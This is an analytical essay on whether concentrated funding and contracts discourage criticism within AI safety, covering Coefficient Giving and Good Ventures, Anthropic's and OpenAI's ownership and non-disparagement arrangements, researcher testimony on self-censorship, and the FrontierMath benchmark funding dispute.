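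If the founders gave AI safety 2% of the pledged sum each year, they would spend more than all the funders on the 2026 list combined. They may give it far less, or nothing. The prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, with no fixed dates or recipients, according to a Chinese-language World Journal report, *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*. Many employees may also become large donors, but they cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

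Anthropic's founders could donate nearly all their shares and still help decide the strategy that grantees might want to criticise. A majority of the seven will direct 50.1% of the votes on key corporate matters through a jointly owned company, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. World Journal adds that a founder can keep a place in the jointly owned company while holding only 2% of the ordinary shares he or she had at the listing.

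Anthropic's revised safety policy recommends that AI developers have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing, according to Transformer. A nonprofit that owns no shares and has received no money may still stand to lose donations it hopes for. METR refuses donations from Anthropic employees, but there was still a dispute over its other donors in 2026.

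The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct tie to a company. It is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs its "AI resilience" team, which covers the safety of AI models. The digest's estimate of $250 million for 2026 would make the foundation the third-largest funder on the list. Including it lowers the Herfindahl index, which is calculated as if every funder were an equally good alternative for every critic. But a critic who argues that OpenAI's strategy is dangerous probably shouldn't count on the foundation for funding. Without the foundation, Coefficient's share for 2026 is 65%, and the index is about 4,800.

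This could make funding for critics rise and fall with the share prices of the companies they criticise. Berger told Semafor that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both completed their listings. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on the companies' valuations. That worry is reasonable for future funding but applies less to current funding, which still comes largely from Facebook. It also assumes that the new donors will want to fund scrutiny, and nobody yet knows what they will fund.

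### Moves, marriages and offices

In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's write-up of the grant disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. Readers could take these ties into account when judging the grant, but they could not tell from the write-up whether it would have gone ahead, or been as large, without them.

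Karnofsky stayed on OpenAI's board until 2021, after the Amodeis had left. He married Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, and joined the company in January 2025 to work on its safety policy, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). He has said that he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. Mint's *IPO*, an article on the founders' stakes, reports that she holds 241.4 million Anthropic shares. They were worth roughly $20 billion at the listing price.

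Karnofsky has run the field's largest funder, Coefficient, sat on the board of one leading developer and led work on the safety policy of another, Anthropic. Coefficient's grantees include people who might want to criticise that policy. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient's grants. It also claims that no mechanism exists to prevent such influence, but it doesn't support this by describing Coefficient's internal rules. Karnofsky's job at Anthropic gives him no power to approve those grants. If he still influences them, it would be because his former colleagues respect him or want to stay on good terms with him, and no grants database would show that.

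Berger, the current chief executive, also has a family tie to a grantee. His wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025, after a decade as a data scientist at Uber. He disclosed this in a footnote to his annual letter. The tie is relevant because Coefficient has funded MATS and he praises it in the same letter. Coefficient made the first grant six years before she was hired, so the tie doesn't cast doubt on that grant.

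Staff have also left the funder for jobs that may put former colleagues on opposite sides of a safety review. Of the big-picture strategists who left Coefficient in 2025, Cotra went to METR, which reviews Anthropic's risk reports, and Carlsmith went to Anthropic.

Constellation, a workspace in Berkeley, has housed people from Open Philanthropy and from several AI safety groups, including Redwood. A researcher there who publishes a criticism of her grantmaker's strategy may have to share a workspace with the grantmaker for months afterwards.

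Anthropic has more visible ties to effective altruism than its rivals. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Attending creates no obligation to anyone, but it makes Anthropic the company where other researchers at the conference are most likely to know somebody and hear about a job.

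One could easily list similar ties in any field where a few hundred people do specialised work in a few cities. To show that AI safety is unusually close-knit, someone would have to make the same list for a field of similar size and age. The list also overrepresents the relationships of prominent people. Reporters cover the marriages of company presidents, and Coefficient's chief executive discloses his own, but a friendship between a junior grantmaker and an applicant leaves no public record, though it could matter more to the applicant.

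### Who works with whom

In 2024, Ahmed and colleagues published a qualitative study of the wider AI safety community that does not rely on well-known names. Princeton CITP, the technology-policy centre where several of them worked, summarises it as an analysis of four sites: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. The researchers argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

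One paper gives the example of an imaginary student who joins a university club, reads *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI, and follows debates on the community's forums. She then takes a job at an AI company, where she builds language models and spends her spare time reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Nobody has paid her to hold an opinion or threatened her for changing it, and if she shares the field's assumptions, she learned them before she had a funder.

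This fits a selection effect better than self-censorship. Newcomers also enter many other fields this way. Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe AI safety in depth, not to compare it with other fields, so their study cannot establish that newcomers to AI safety end up thinking more alike than young economists do. The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, recounts the issue editors' argument that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists constrain what mainstream computer science publications can contain.

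Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often people who work on AI safety write papers with people who work on AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies present harms such as biased algorithms. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords, then a language model, to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classed each author as safety, ethics or mixed by the keywords in the author's papers. Their co-authorship network includes only the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

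A study of co-authorship between AI safety and AI ethics researchers reports that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same camp. The figure was 73.5% for safety authors alone and 68.2% for ethics authors alone. These three percentages are exactly consistent if the calculation leaves out collaborations with mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network. The divide is therefore between specialists, who are only about half of the authors. It is wide, since only about half of the specialists' collaborations would have stayed within one camp if they had chosen partners at random.

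Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links between safety and ethics depend on a handful of people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. The figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else, rather than from the split between safety and ethics. Their measure of distance is better evidence of a gap. Only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

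Roytburg and Miller say that AI ethics and AI safety have separate conferences, departments and funding, so an ethicist could attack a safety strategy without risking a grant from Coefficient. She also wouldn't need to write papers with safety researchers, and would be less independent if she did. But many ethicists think that concern about existential risk distracts from harms that are already happening, so, in Loury's terms, safety researchers may read even a precise objection from an ethicist as a sign that she dismisses the danger.

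The study can't show why the camps write few papers together. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, but studying different problems would also lead to few joint papers. Their data don't include grants, employers, friendships, journals, preprints, company reports, or the web forums where much of the argument about AI safety strategy takes place.

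### Exposure and effect

Records like these show what a critic could lose and who could take it away. They are worst at recording things that didn't happen. A grants database, for example, lists only successful applications. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The database can show that a group has no grant, but not whether the funder was protecting a company or thought the campaign wouldn't work.

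Even well-documented ties can support opposite conclusions. SaferAI's main funder, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic, and an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board comments on its rating method. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first among the companies it rates, but it has also cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. A reader could cite the ranking as evidence that the ties soften the ratings, or the cut as evidence that they don't. Neither is conclusive, because Anthropic might deserve to rank first, or might deserve an even lower score. To find out, people with no ties to Tallinn or Anthropic would have to rate the same companies on the same evidence and compare their results with SaferAI's.

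## What researchers and funders say about self-censorship

Grant records can't show what people decided not to publish, but some researchers have explained why they held back or wrote under another name. Many were writing about effective altruism or existential risk in general rather than AI safety in particular, though the same funders often pay for this work too. Nearly all had something to gain or lose from what they said.

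### Cremer and Kemp on "Democratising Risk"

In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer describes their field as "funded, populated, and driven by EAs" (effective altruists) and recalls that she and Kemp had come to think much of its methodology made no sense. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they called for a more diverse field and more democratic policy recommendations. They also wanted researchers to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the ethics of extinction.

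Cremer says that people who discussed the paper with her before publication were uncomfortable about it appearing at all, and that someone told her it would damage an institution. Readers of her original account took it to describe threats of censorship and defunding. They also discussed a reviewer's question about whether the two authors hated longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority. Cremer refuses to name the people whose actions she criticises because she wants the debate to be about incentives, not individuals. That may be considerate, but it also prevents others from asking those people for their version.

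Some readers doubted the story when they learned that Émile Torres, who by then wanted to turn people against effective altruism, had worked on a very early draft with Kemp. They thought it was deceptive not to list Torres as an author, and said that reviewers who believed they were reading Torres's work had more excuse for hostility. Cremer replied on the EA Forum that the people whose reactions she had described knew nothing about the early draft. She had first seen it in December 2020, and the published paper was roughly the 26th version, after comments from about 30 people. If she is right, Torres's involvement can't explain the reactions. But this depends on her account, and she wasn't sure whether anybody had told Kemp not to write with Torres.

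Cremer says that she and Kemp parted from Torres mainly over content and tone, but admits that they also considered how readers would react. By early 2021, she writes, Torres had become "an emotional signal for EAs to discount" anything with Torres's name on it. Loury's theory predicts this sort of caution, because it holds that listeners judge a speaker by what kind of person would say such a thing.

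The two authors also worked hard on a tone that effective altruists would accept, and outsiders found the paper too timid. Whether this was self-censorship depends on why they did it. According to Cremer, they softened the paper so that people would listen, and still published its main arguments under their own names.

After publication, effective altruists treated her kindly, and she hoped her example would reassure others ("see it's not so bad!"). She thanked a commenter called Nick for a public statement that she thought would help "anyone who might worry about funding". But a year or so later, she was sick of hearing from effective altruists that she argued in bad faith. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of the movement's big donors, had collapsed, and she was giving interviews about the movement's failings. She had tried to get others to speak publicly and failed.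 She thought this was probably because they would have so little control over how journalists used their words, which suggests they feared the press more than their funders.

Cremer had also tried criticising in private. She took a list of reforms to a meeting with Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, who could act on them, and later emailed him ways to test decentralised funding. He said he was busy and would forward the email to his team. She says she never heard from anyone again and that her criticism changed nothing. MacAskill may have thought the proposals weak, or he may really have been busy.

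### Anonymous critics

After the FTX collapse, a group calling itself ConcernedEAs published *Doing EA Better* (2023), a long critique of how effective altruism handles expertise, evidence and power. The group expected many effective altruists to agree with much of it. It thought these people had not said so publicly because speaking out would risk their careers, their access to the movement's spaces and their "likelihood of ever getting funded again". The group gave the same reasons for its own anonymity.

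In *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, an extract from the longer post, they argued that the movement welcomes some kinds of criticism but resists what they called "deep" critiques. Telling a foundation to stop funding a whole line of work would presumably count as deep. They later conceded that they had neglected seniority, since an established figure can say things that a newcomer can't.

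They were sure that funders who promised to welcome critical applicants meant it, but they distrusted the promise because they saw few, if any, deep critics among the people who got money. In comments on the EA Forum, they said they would probably stay anonymous until someone sent "costly signals" that deep public criticism would not harm a person's career, funding or social prospects. A large grant to a harsh critic would presumably count as one, since a funder that meant to punish critics would be unlikely to make such a grant.

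When readers asked for examples of suppressed work, the group replied that there were few because fear had stopped people from publishing it. This makes the claim very hard to refute, since a missing critique looks the same whether someone suppressed it or nobody thought of it. The group's better evidence was a handful of commenters who wrote that they had kept quiet on particular issues for fear of losing funding or access. They were responding to a post about this fear, so their comments don't show how many others felt the same.

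Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, replied publicly to the group and said he was sorry that they felt the need to be anonymous. He said Open Philanthropy tried to judge applicants by their accomplishments and proposals, without penalising beliefs it disagreed with. In his view, a "lack of output or proposals that fit our goals" was much more likely to explain a rejection than an unwelcome opinion. He conceded that anyone whose work suited only one funder could reasonably feel that the situation was fragile and called for a lot of care.

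Karnofsky's explanation does not rule out a selection effect. A request for a year's salary to show that the funder's goals are mistaken does not fit those goals. The grantmaker could reject it without resentment, and the applicant could reasonably conclude that nobody will pay for deep criticism.

A commenter, A.C. Skraeling, rewrote Karnofsky's reply as a series of insulting paraphrases, including "trust me anyway!" The forum's moderators banned Skraeling for a month for attributing insulting words to Karnofsky. They objected to the tone, not the position, but that might not have reassured an anxious reader.

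In 2023 pseudonymous authors also published critiques of AI safety laboratories, which are more relevant here than general complaints about effective altruism. An author who uses a pseudonym presumably expects trouble if she signs her name. She may fear how a funder, a friend or a prospective employer would react, perhaps wrongly. Readers can still check her argument if it relies on public evidence, but they can't check whether she works for a rival laboratory.

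Forum users disagreed about how to interpret these "burner accounts". *The number of burner accounts is too damn high* called them a sign that "we're failing at something", and its author admitted to feeling like a coward when holding back to protect their reputation. Another user thought the claim that powerful people never forgive criticism was usually false, especially in effective altruism, and that anonymity let people smear others without being accountable. The first post is evidence that at least one person did hold back. Even if the second user is right about the likely consequences of criticism, the fear of them would still be real. A reform-minded lawyer commenting on *Doing EA Better* felt free to say anything because they had accepted nothing of value from the movement except one free book.

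### Guessing what the funder will think

Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, wrote in 2026 that he had sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He argued that a single programme officer's judgement can practically decide whether a grantee survives. His account is firsthand, which makes it stronger evidence than most, but he doesn't say which organisations these were or what they were proposing. He also manages a global health fund, so the meetings may have had nothing to do with AI. He acknowledges that his business could benefit if rich donors looked beyond Coefficient, and tells readers to discount his argument accordingly.

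The question he overheard is also sensible, because employees' jobs at a nonprofit can depend on what its main funder thinks of a new plan. The question is evidence of self-censorship only if the group then drops a criticism it believes.

Another commenter had encountered the problem while working as a funder. This person wrote that grantees who depend on one source of money have an incentive to cater to it and keep quiet about possible criticisms, and that the lack of honest feedback had been hard to fix. The commenter thought Open Philanthropy welcomed critique more than just about any other philanthropy, but believed that people were still intimidated. The example given was Open Philanthropy's $70 million grant to the Gates Foundation, which had an endowment of $55 billion. The only criticism the commenter had seen of the programme behind this grant came from another funder, who didn't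 depend on Open Philanthropy's money. The commenter allowed that there may have been a perfectly good reason for the grant, but one would expect somebody to ask what it was.

In a separate exchange, one person wished that nonprofit leaders were "made of tougher stuff" and less inclined to follow funding incentives. Someone else replied that people come to believe whatever suits the incentives, organisations choose leaders who fit the funding situation, and people with other goals get frustrated and leave, so toughness wasn't really the issue. The first commenter mostly agreed and withdrew an earlier remark about defunding as too categorical, saying that a group that went its own way might take a discount of 20 to 30% and be on a "shorter leash", but would not lose everything.

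Researchers at AI companies may stay quiet because their employer forbids them to publish, which is not self-censorship, though outsiders can't easily tell the difference. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that OpenAI and DeepMind used to be fairly relaxed about basic research, but that from around 2022 such companies clamped down on what staff could publish and post online as they commercialised their products. Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been relatively well insulated from commercial pressure and that this would probably be harder now.

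### Habryka's account and Muehlhauser's reply

Open Philanthropy also depended on a donor, Good Ventures. Oliver Habryka, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, thinks much of the pressure came from Good Ventures. He agreed that Open Philanthropy's staff would work with people who were highly critical of Open Philanthropy. But his "honest best guess" was that Good Ventures was much less tolerant, so publicly criticising it or Dustin Moskovitz could affect whether a grant went through. He thought criticising Open Philanthropy would matter too, but much less.

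Habryka argued that Open Philanthropy's staff also had reason to agree with Good Ventures, because long-running disagreements tend to damage such a relationship. He expected this to bias their estimates of how much good a grant would do wherever Good Ventures had strong views about reputation. If he is right, the field's largest grantmaker had much the same reason as its grantees to avoid disagreeing with its funder. In a May 2025 podcast, he claimed that since 2023 or early 2024 Open Philanthropy had wanted grants to carry "obviously low reputational risk", whereas low risk had previously been enough. Open Philanthropy sent a written response but declined to take part in the recording, according to Longterm Wiki.

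By Habryka's account, Lightcone could no longer get grants through Open Philanthropy after Good Ventures withdrew from several areas in 2024. He has said that he respects a huge number of people at Open Philanthropy and also has "many hard feelings and grievances". He therefore has a motive to exaggerate, but also less to lose by speaking. His concession that Open Philanthropy works with its critics is more believable than his complaints, because it weakens his own case.

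Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy grants at Open Philanthropy, gave the fullest reply from the funder's side. In a statement posted in late 2024, he said that it was "fine and normal for grantees to disagree with us". He said Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who had major disagreements with it about the fundamental premises of its work on catastrophic risk, including whether AI poses catastrophic risks at all. He added that a grant did not mean Open Philanthropy endorsed everything about the recipient, and that its grantees often disagreed with each other and sometimes lobbied for nearly opposite policies.

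Muehlhauser thought AI companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions, and that people should criticise their reckless behaviour and protect whistleblowers. Several Open Philanthropy grantees regularly criticised leading AI companies in official communications, as did many senior employees of grantees, but he thought this happened "too infrequently". Grantees also regularly proposed rules that nearly all the companies seemed to oppose.

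He said that Open Philanthropy turned down the vast majority of funding opportunities, for all sorts of reasons. Often it thought the work was good but a better fit for someone else, and most of the guesses he had heard from outsiders about its reasons were wrong. His colleagues also advised more than 20 other philanthropists, and in the previous year they had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors, some of it to organisations that Good Ventures had stopped funding. He said that Good Ventures was among the most flexible of the AI funders they advised, and that he hoped several more funders of its size would appear.

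Muehlhauser's statement that Open Philanthropy funded hundreds of dissenters is strong evidence that it didn't demand agreement. But he didn't say how many dissenters had applied, so readers can't compare their success rate with that of other applicants. The number of funded dissenters also doesn't show how many people published work testing the funder's strategy, because a researcher who doubts that AI is dangerous might spend her grant on something unrelated to it.

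Some readers doubted that Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticised AI companies very often, so Muehlhauser posted examples that a colleague had collected. A reader asked whether the listed journalists from Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, had received Open Philanthropy's money. They hadn't, and Muehlhauser corrected the mistake. The remaining examples still show people funded by Open Philanthropy criticising AI companies. But the list only covers criticism of companies, and a grantee can feel much less safe criticising the foundation that pays her than criticising OpenAI.

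Grantees may have criticized less than he wanted because they wrongly assumed that their funder wanted them to be quiet. Or they may have understood correctly what the funder wanted, but worried about losing access to a company's models or the chance of a job there.

Habryka had pieced together from things he'd heard that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center". Muehlhauser's statement called AI policy work for conservative audiences especially urgent and said that his team regularly recommended such work to several funders. A reader in the discussion noticed that he hadn't said whether Good Ventures was one of them. Muehlhauser then confirmed that Good Ventures had ruled out funding some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy. He added that the boundaries were fuzzy and nowhere near as wide as Habryka claimed, and that Good Ventures did fund people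 who worked with Republicans. Habryka's claim was exaggerated, but there was a real restriction, which an applicant could not have learned about from Muehlhauser's original statement. Muehlhauser said he would answer only a few of Habryka's other points, so the fact that he didn't address the claim about critics of Good Ventures isn't much evidence either way.

They also disagreed about how much of the money Good Ventures controlled. Habryka said it was about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and Muehlhauser said this was untrue, including for his own team. Someone cited a large pooled fund as a counterexample. Habryka thought other donors had put in $20 million a year, and he credited Open Philanthropy with half of that. He compared this $10 million with about $600 million a year from Good Ventures and said it would take three such funds to reach even 5%.

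The figures for 2025 are less lopsided. Counting only half of the fifth that came from other donors, as Habryka did for the pooled fund, puts Good Ventures' share at about 89%. A grantee who offended Good Ventures could have applied to other donors, but little money was available from them.

Muehlhauser later responded to a different suspicion, that people tone down how dangerous they think AI is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject, argues that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. He suspects that effective altruists use milder phrases largely because of what they can say "in polite company". Muehlhauser replied that his own reasoning since 2010 had led him to think that everyone would probably die or lose nearly all power under anything close to current conditions. He was less certain than Yudkowsky because he doubted that anyone could be so confident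 about poorly understood technology, and he thought this explained more of the difference than social pressure did. He wanted people who held the stronger view to argue it loudly and repeatedly. His explanation of his own wording may not apply to other people, and as a grantmaker he has less to fear from funders than an applicant does.

### How common the fear is

No published survey appears to have asked AI safety researchers directly whether they have withheld a criticism for fear of a funder or employer. The nearest thing is the comments under *Doing EA Better*, but they have no defined sample or standard question, so they can't show what share of researchers have done this.

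An ordinary anonymous survey might not help much either. The former funder who wrote about the Gates grant pointed out that a specific criticism usually reveals which grant it concerns and who is making it. A survey could avoid this by asking only whether people had held back criticism, not what they would have said. To protect respondents further, researchers could use a list experiment. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus "I have withheld a criticism of a funder". Everyone reports only how many are true of them, so nobody has to admit directly to withholding a criticism. If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, about 30% have withheld one.

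AI safety is a small field, so the sample would be small and the estimate imprecise. With 200 people in each group and a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of about 1), the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way, so an estimate of 30% could mean a true figure anywhere from 10% to 50%. A direct question would give a more precise answer, but only if frightened people answered it honestly.

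Without a survey, it is easy to overestimate or underestimate the fear. Testimony will understate the problem if the most frightened people say nothing even under a pseudonym. It will also miss the selection effect and agenda-setting almost entirely, since neither leaves anyone with a suppressed criticism to report.

Rejected applicants can bias the estimate in the other direction. If a funder rejects 90% of applications regardless of the applicants' opinions, and a hundred of its critics apply, about ninety will be able to say truthfully that they criticised the funder and then failed to get a grant. Some will connect the two, while the ten or so who got money have little reason to post about it. Muehlhauser's remark that most guesses about refusals are wrong is consistent with this. But grantmakers can also misread their own motives, and one who finds a critic's proposal "unpromising" may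 not know how much the criticism influenced that judgment.

The testimony establishes that some people fear criticism will hurt their grants, careers, invitations and reputation, or make readers see them as enemies. It is much weaker evidence that these fears are justified. Cremer and ConcernedEAs describe warnings and expectations, but neither points to a grant that a funder took away because of something they had published. This is somewhat reassuring, but perhaps less than it seems, because funders would have no criticism to punish if their grantees all kept quiet.

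## Episodes in which money or contracts bore on criticism

Four disputes between May 2024 and October 2025 revealed some of the payments, contracts and legal demands that might discourage criticism. A philanthropic funder stopped paying for work in only one of them, and that case is the hardest to interpret.

### Good Ventures leaves several areas

On 14 June 2024, Berger wrote on the EA Forum that Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main donor, was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" (*An update from Good Ventures*, 2024). He apologised to the grantees who would lose money and called heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk. Good Ventures said the cuts came to less than 5% of annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. If it was giving about $600 million a year, as Habryka estimated, 5% would be $30 million, nearly as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to AI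 safety in 2025. A small cut by a large donor can therefore remove most of a small field's funding.

Neither organisation published a full list of what Good Ventures was dropping. Berger said it would not fund research on digital minds, meaning whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Forum users said it was also dropping work on wild animals, farmed shrimp and other invertebrates. Habryka said Lightcone also lost its access to grants.

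Other funders replaced only part of the money. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, had relied on Good Ventures for much of its work on invertebrates and wild animals. A few months after the announcement, someone there wrote that another donor, The Navigation Fund, would support its insect work through 2026, but that its other projects in these areas had no secure funding. It had raised some money for research on digital minds, but had no long-term commitment. Open Philanthropy also put more effort into working with other donors, and Berger (2025) described the year as a major change of direction in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*.

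Good Ventures said it had taken on too much and wanted to narrow its work to strategies its leaders felt "more bought in" to. It also said that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision and that the cuts were not a judgment on the value of the grantees' work. Habryka suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna did not think the work was valuable and disliked things that might hurt their reputations or were just "weird".

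Moskovitz answered him and others under the announcement. He said all the areas were valuable in expectation, but each grant also used up attention, energy and political influence, and caused stress. He was already anxious about retribution for his political work that year. A group that had received a 2019 grant later backed a controversial district attorney, and people in San Francisco blamed Moskovitz for supporting the man, though he hadn't voted for him. Moskovitz at first accepted Habryka's guess about reputation, then partly took this back because readers kept reducing all his reasons to public relations.

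Grantees' opinions, or those of people they associated with, seem to have played some part. Moskovitz objected to rationalists, the community around the forum LessWrong, which Lightcone runs, for making room for people with fringe views. He wrote, "I don't want to wake up anymore to somebody I personally loathe getting platformed", and he did not want to find that he had paid for the platform. This objection to a grantee's associates would apply equally to a grantee who had never criticised Good Ventures, and it doesn't explain why he stopped funding work on shrimp. Lightcone's case is more ambiguous because Habryka had criticised Open Philanthropy for years. Nobody has produced a document that shows whether the reason was his criticism or Lightcone's associations.

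After Habryka told him how Open Philanthropy's staff felt, Moskovitz replied that, based on this, "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he had not intended it and would try to mitigate it. He was relying on Habryka's impression, so his reply doesn't independently confirm the effect.

Criticism may have made Good Ventures harder to scrutinise. Moskovitz said he would choose to be "less legible" and not explain specific decisions, because effective altruists used each new detail to start another fight. That is understandable, but a grantee who doesn't know which subjects the donor dislikes may avoid far more subjects than necessary.

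On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds and would consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and some research on the long-term future. The episode mainly concerns agenda-setting. For almost 16 months, a donor's limited time and particular dislikes helped decide which questions people could get paid to study, regardless of the answers they might have reached.

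### OpenAI's departure agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity that "vested", or became theirs, as they worked. A letter gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release of legal claims if they wanted to keep their vested equity, according to a Vox report quoted by the blogger Hasnain. In May 2024, Vox's Kelsey Piper revealed that the release barred them from ever criticising the company, and even from acknowledging that the release existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke, could lose equity that was probably worth millions of dollars.

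The secrecy probably misled outsiders more than the ban itself did. Suppose a company has a serious problem, and each person who leaves has a 20% chance of saying so publicly if nothing stops them. The chance that 20 people all leave quietly is then about 1%, so their silence would be strong evidence that nothing is wrong. If a contract cuts each person's chance of speaking to 1%, all 20 will stay quiet about 82% of the time. Their silence is then very weak evidence, but an outsider who doesn't know about the contract will still find it reassuring.

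Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as responding that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Business Insider reported that Vox then published company documents, including incorporation papers that Altman had signed in April 2023. According to Gizmodo, Altman and other senior executives had signed documents that put former employees' equity at risk.

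A chief executive may sign long legal documents without reading every clause, so Altman's signature doesn't prove he knew about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, is harder to excuse. He told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and the company had noticed it only about a month earlier, but he had signed the letter that set the 60-day deadline.

In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he had known (Fortune, 2025). Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor, but he made the accusation in a formal court declaration.

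On 23 May 2024 OpenAI released most former employees from the agreements, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It told them it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. As with funders, the absence of known punishments is only weak evidence that nobody stayed quiet.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that in June a group of current and former staff accused OpenAI of reckless haste and of using harsh tactics to stop people voicing concerns. This fits with the agreements having suppressed criticism, but criticism would probably have increased anyway, because several safety researchers had just left the company and reporters had become keen to talk to anyone who had worked there. One of the most prominent critics, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign when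 he left, and had already said publicly that he no longer trusted the company's leaders.

Anthropic had used milder terms. That summer Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on LessWrong that it had included non-disparagement clauses by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said that using them routinely conflicted with the company's mission and that Anthropic was removing them. He regretted that some earlier agreements had been unclear about whether people could disclose them. He said that anyone who had signed such a clause could say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against people who raised safety concerns. That promise would protect a former employee who criticised Anthropic's commercial strategy, for example, only if the criticism counted as a safety concern.

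Both companies' clauses could cause self-censorship, but OpenAI's made speaking far more expensive. A departing OpenAI researcher stood to lose pay she had already earned, whereas a grantee who offends a foundation may lose money she hopes to get next year. The ban lasted for life, so the researcher could not escape it by changing employers.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. When it built FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems, its main funder was Open Philanthropy, according to an article quoted by Slashdot. Epoch approached several potential funders for the test and ended up with OpenAI. Groups that rely on one foundation are usually advised to find a second source of money, but Epoch's second source was a company whose models it would be testing.

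Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor. Epoch requested that permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but did not get it until shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with a previous best of 2.0%.

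Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper that day, but didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had seen solutions. In January a contractor using the name Meemi complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that many people who had worked on the test knew nothing about the company's role. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write problems. Most thought that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's summary of the complaint, and they had signed agreements to keep the problems secret.

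Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments. He said Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but had not done so systematically and had not named the company. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding source, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch later said the contract had barred it only from publicly naming OpenAI without permission, not from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The two accounts are roughly compatible, but together they mean that the contract explains only part of Epoch's failure to disclose.

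Some readers were more concerned about the company's access to the test than about its money. A company that can run a test at any time can try it on dozens of small experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score. Mathematicians who thought they were helping to warn the world about dangerous systems might therefore have helped a company build them faster. Other readers thought the public benefit of a good test outweighed the harm from any such speed-up.

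Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Fortune (2025) asked OpenAI whether it had used its access in training o3, but had received no answer by publication. Besiroglu also mentioned a separate set of problems that Epoch could use for independent checks, but Epoch's lead mathematician wrote that this set was still in development. He personally believed the o3 score, but said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had run its own test.

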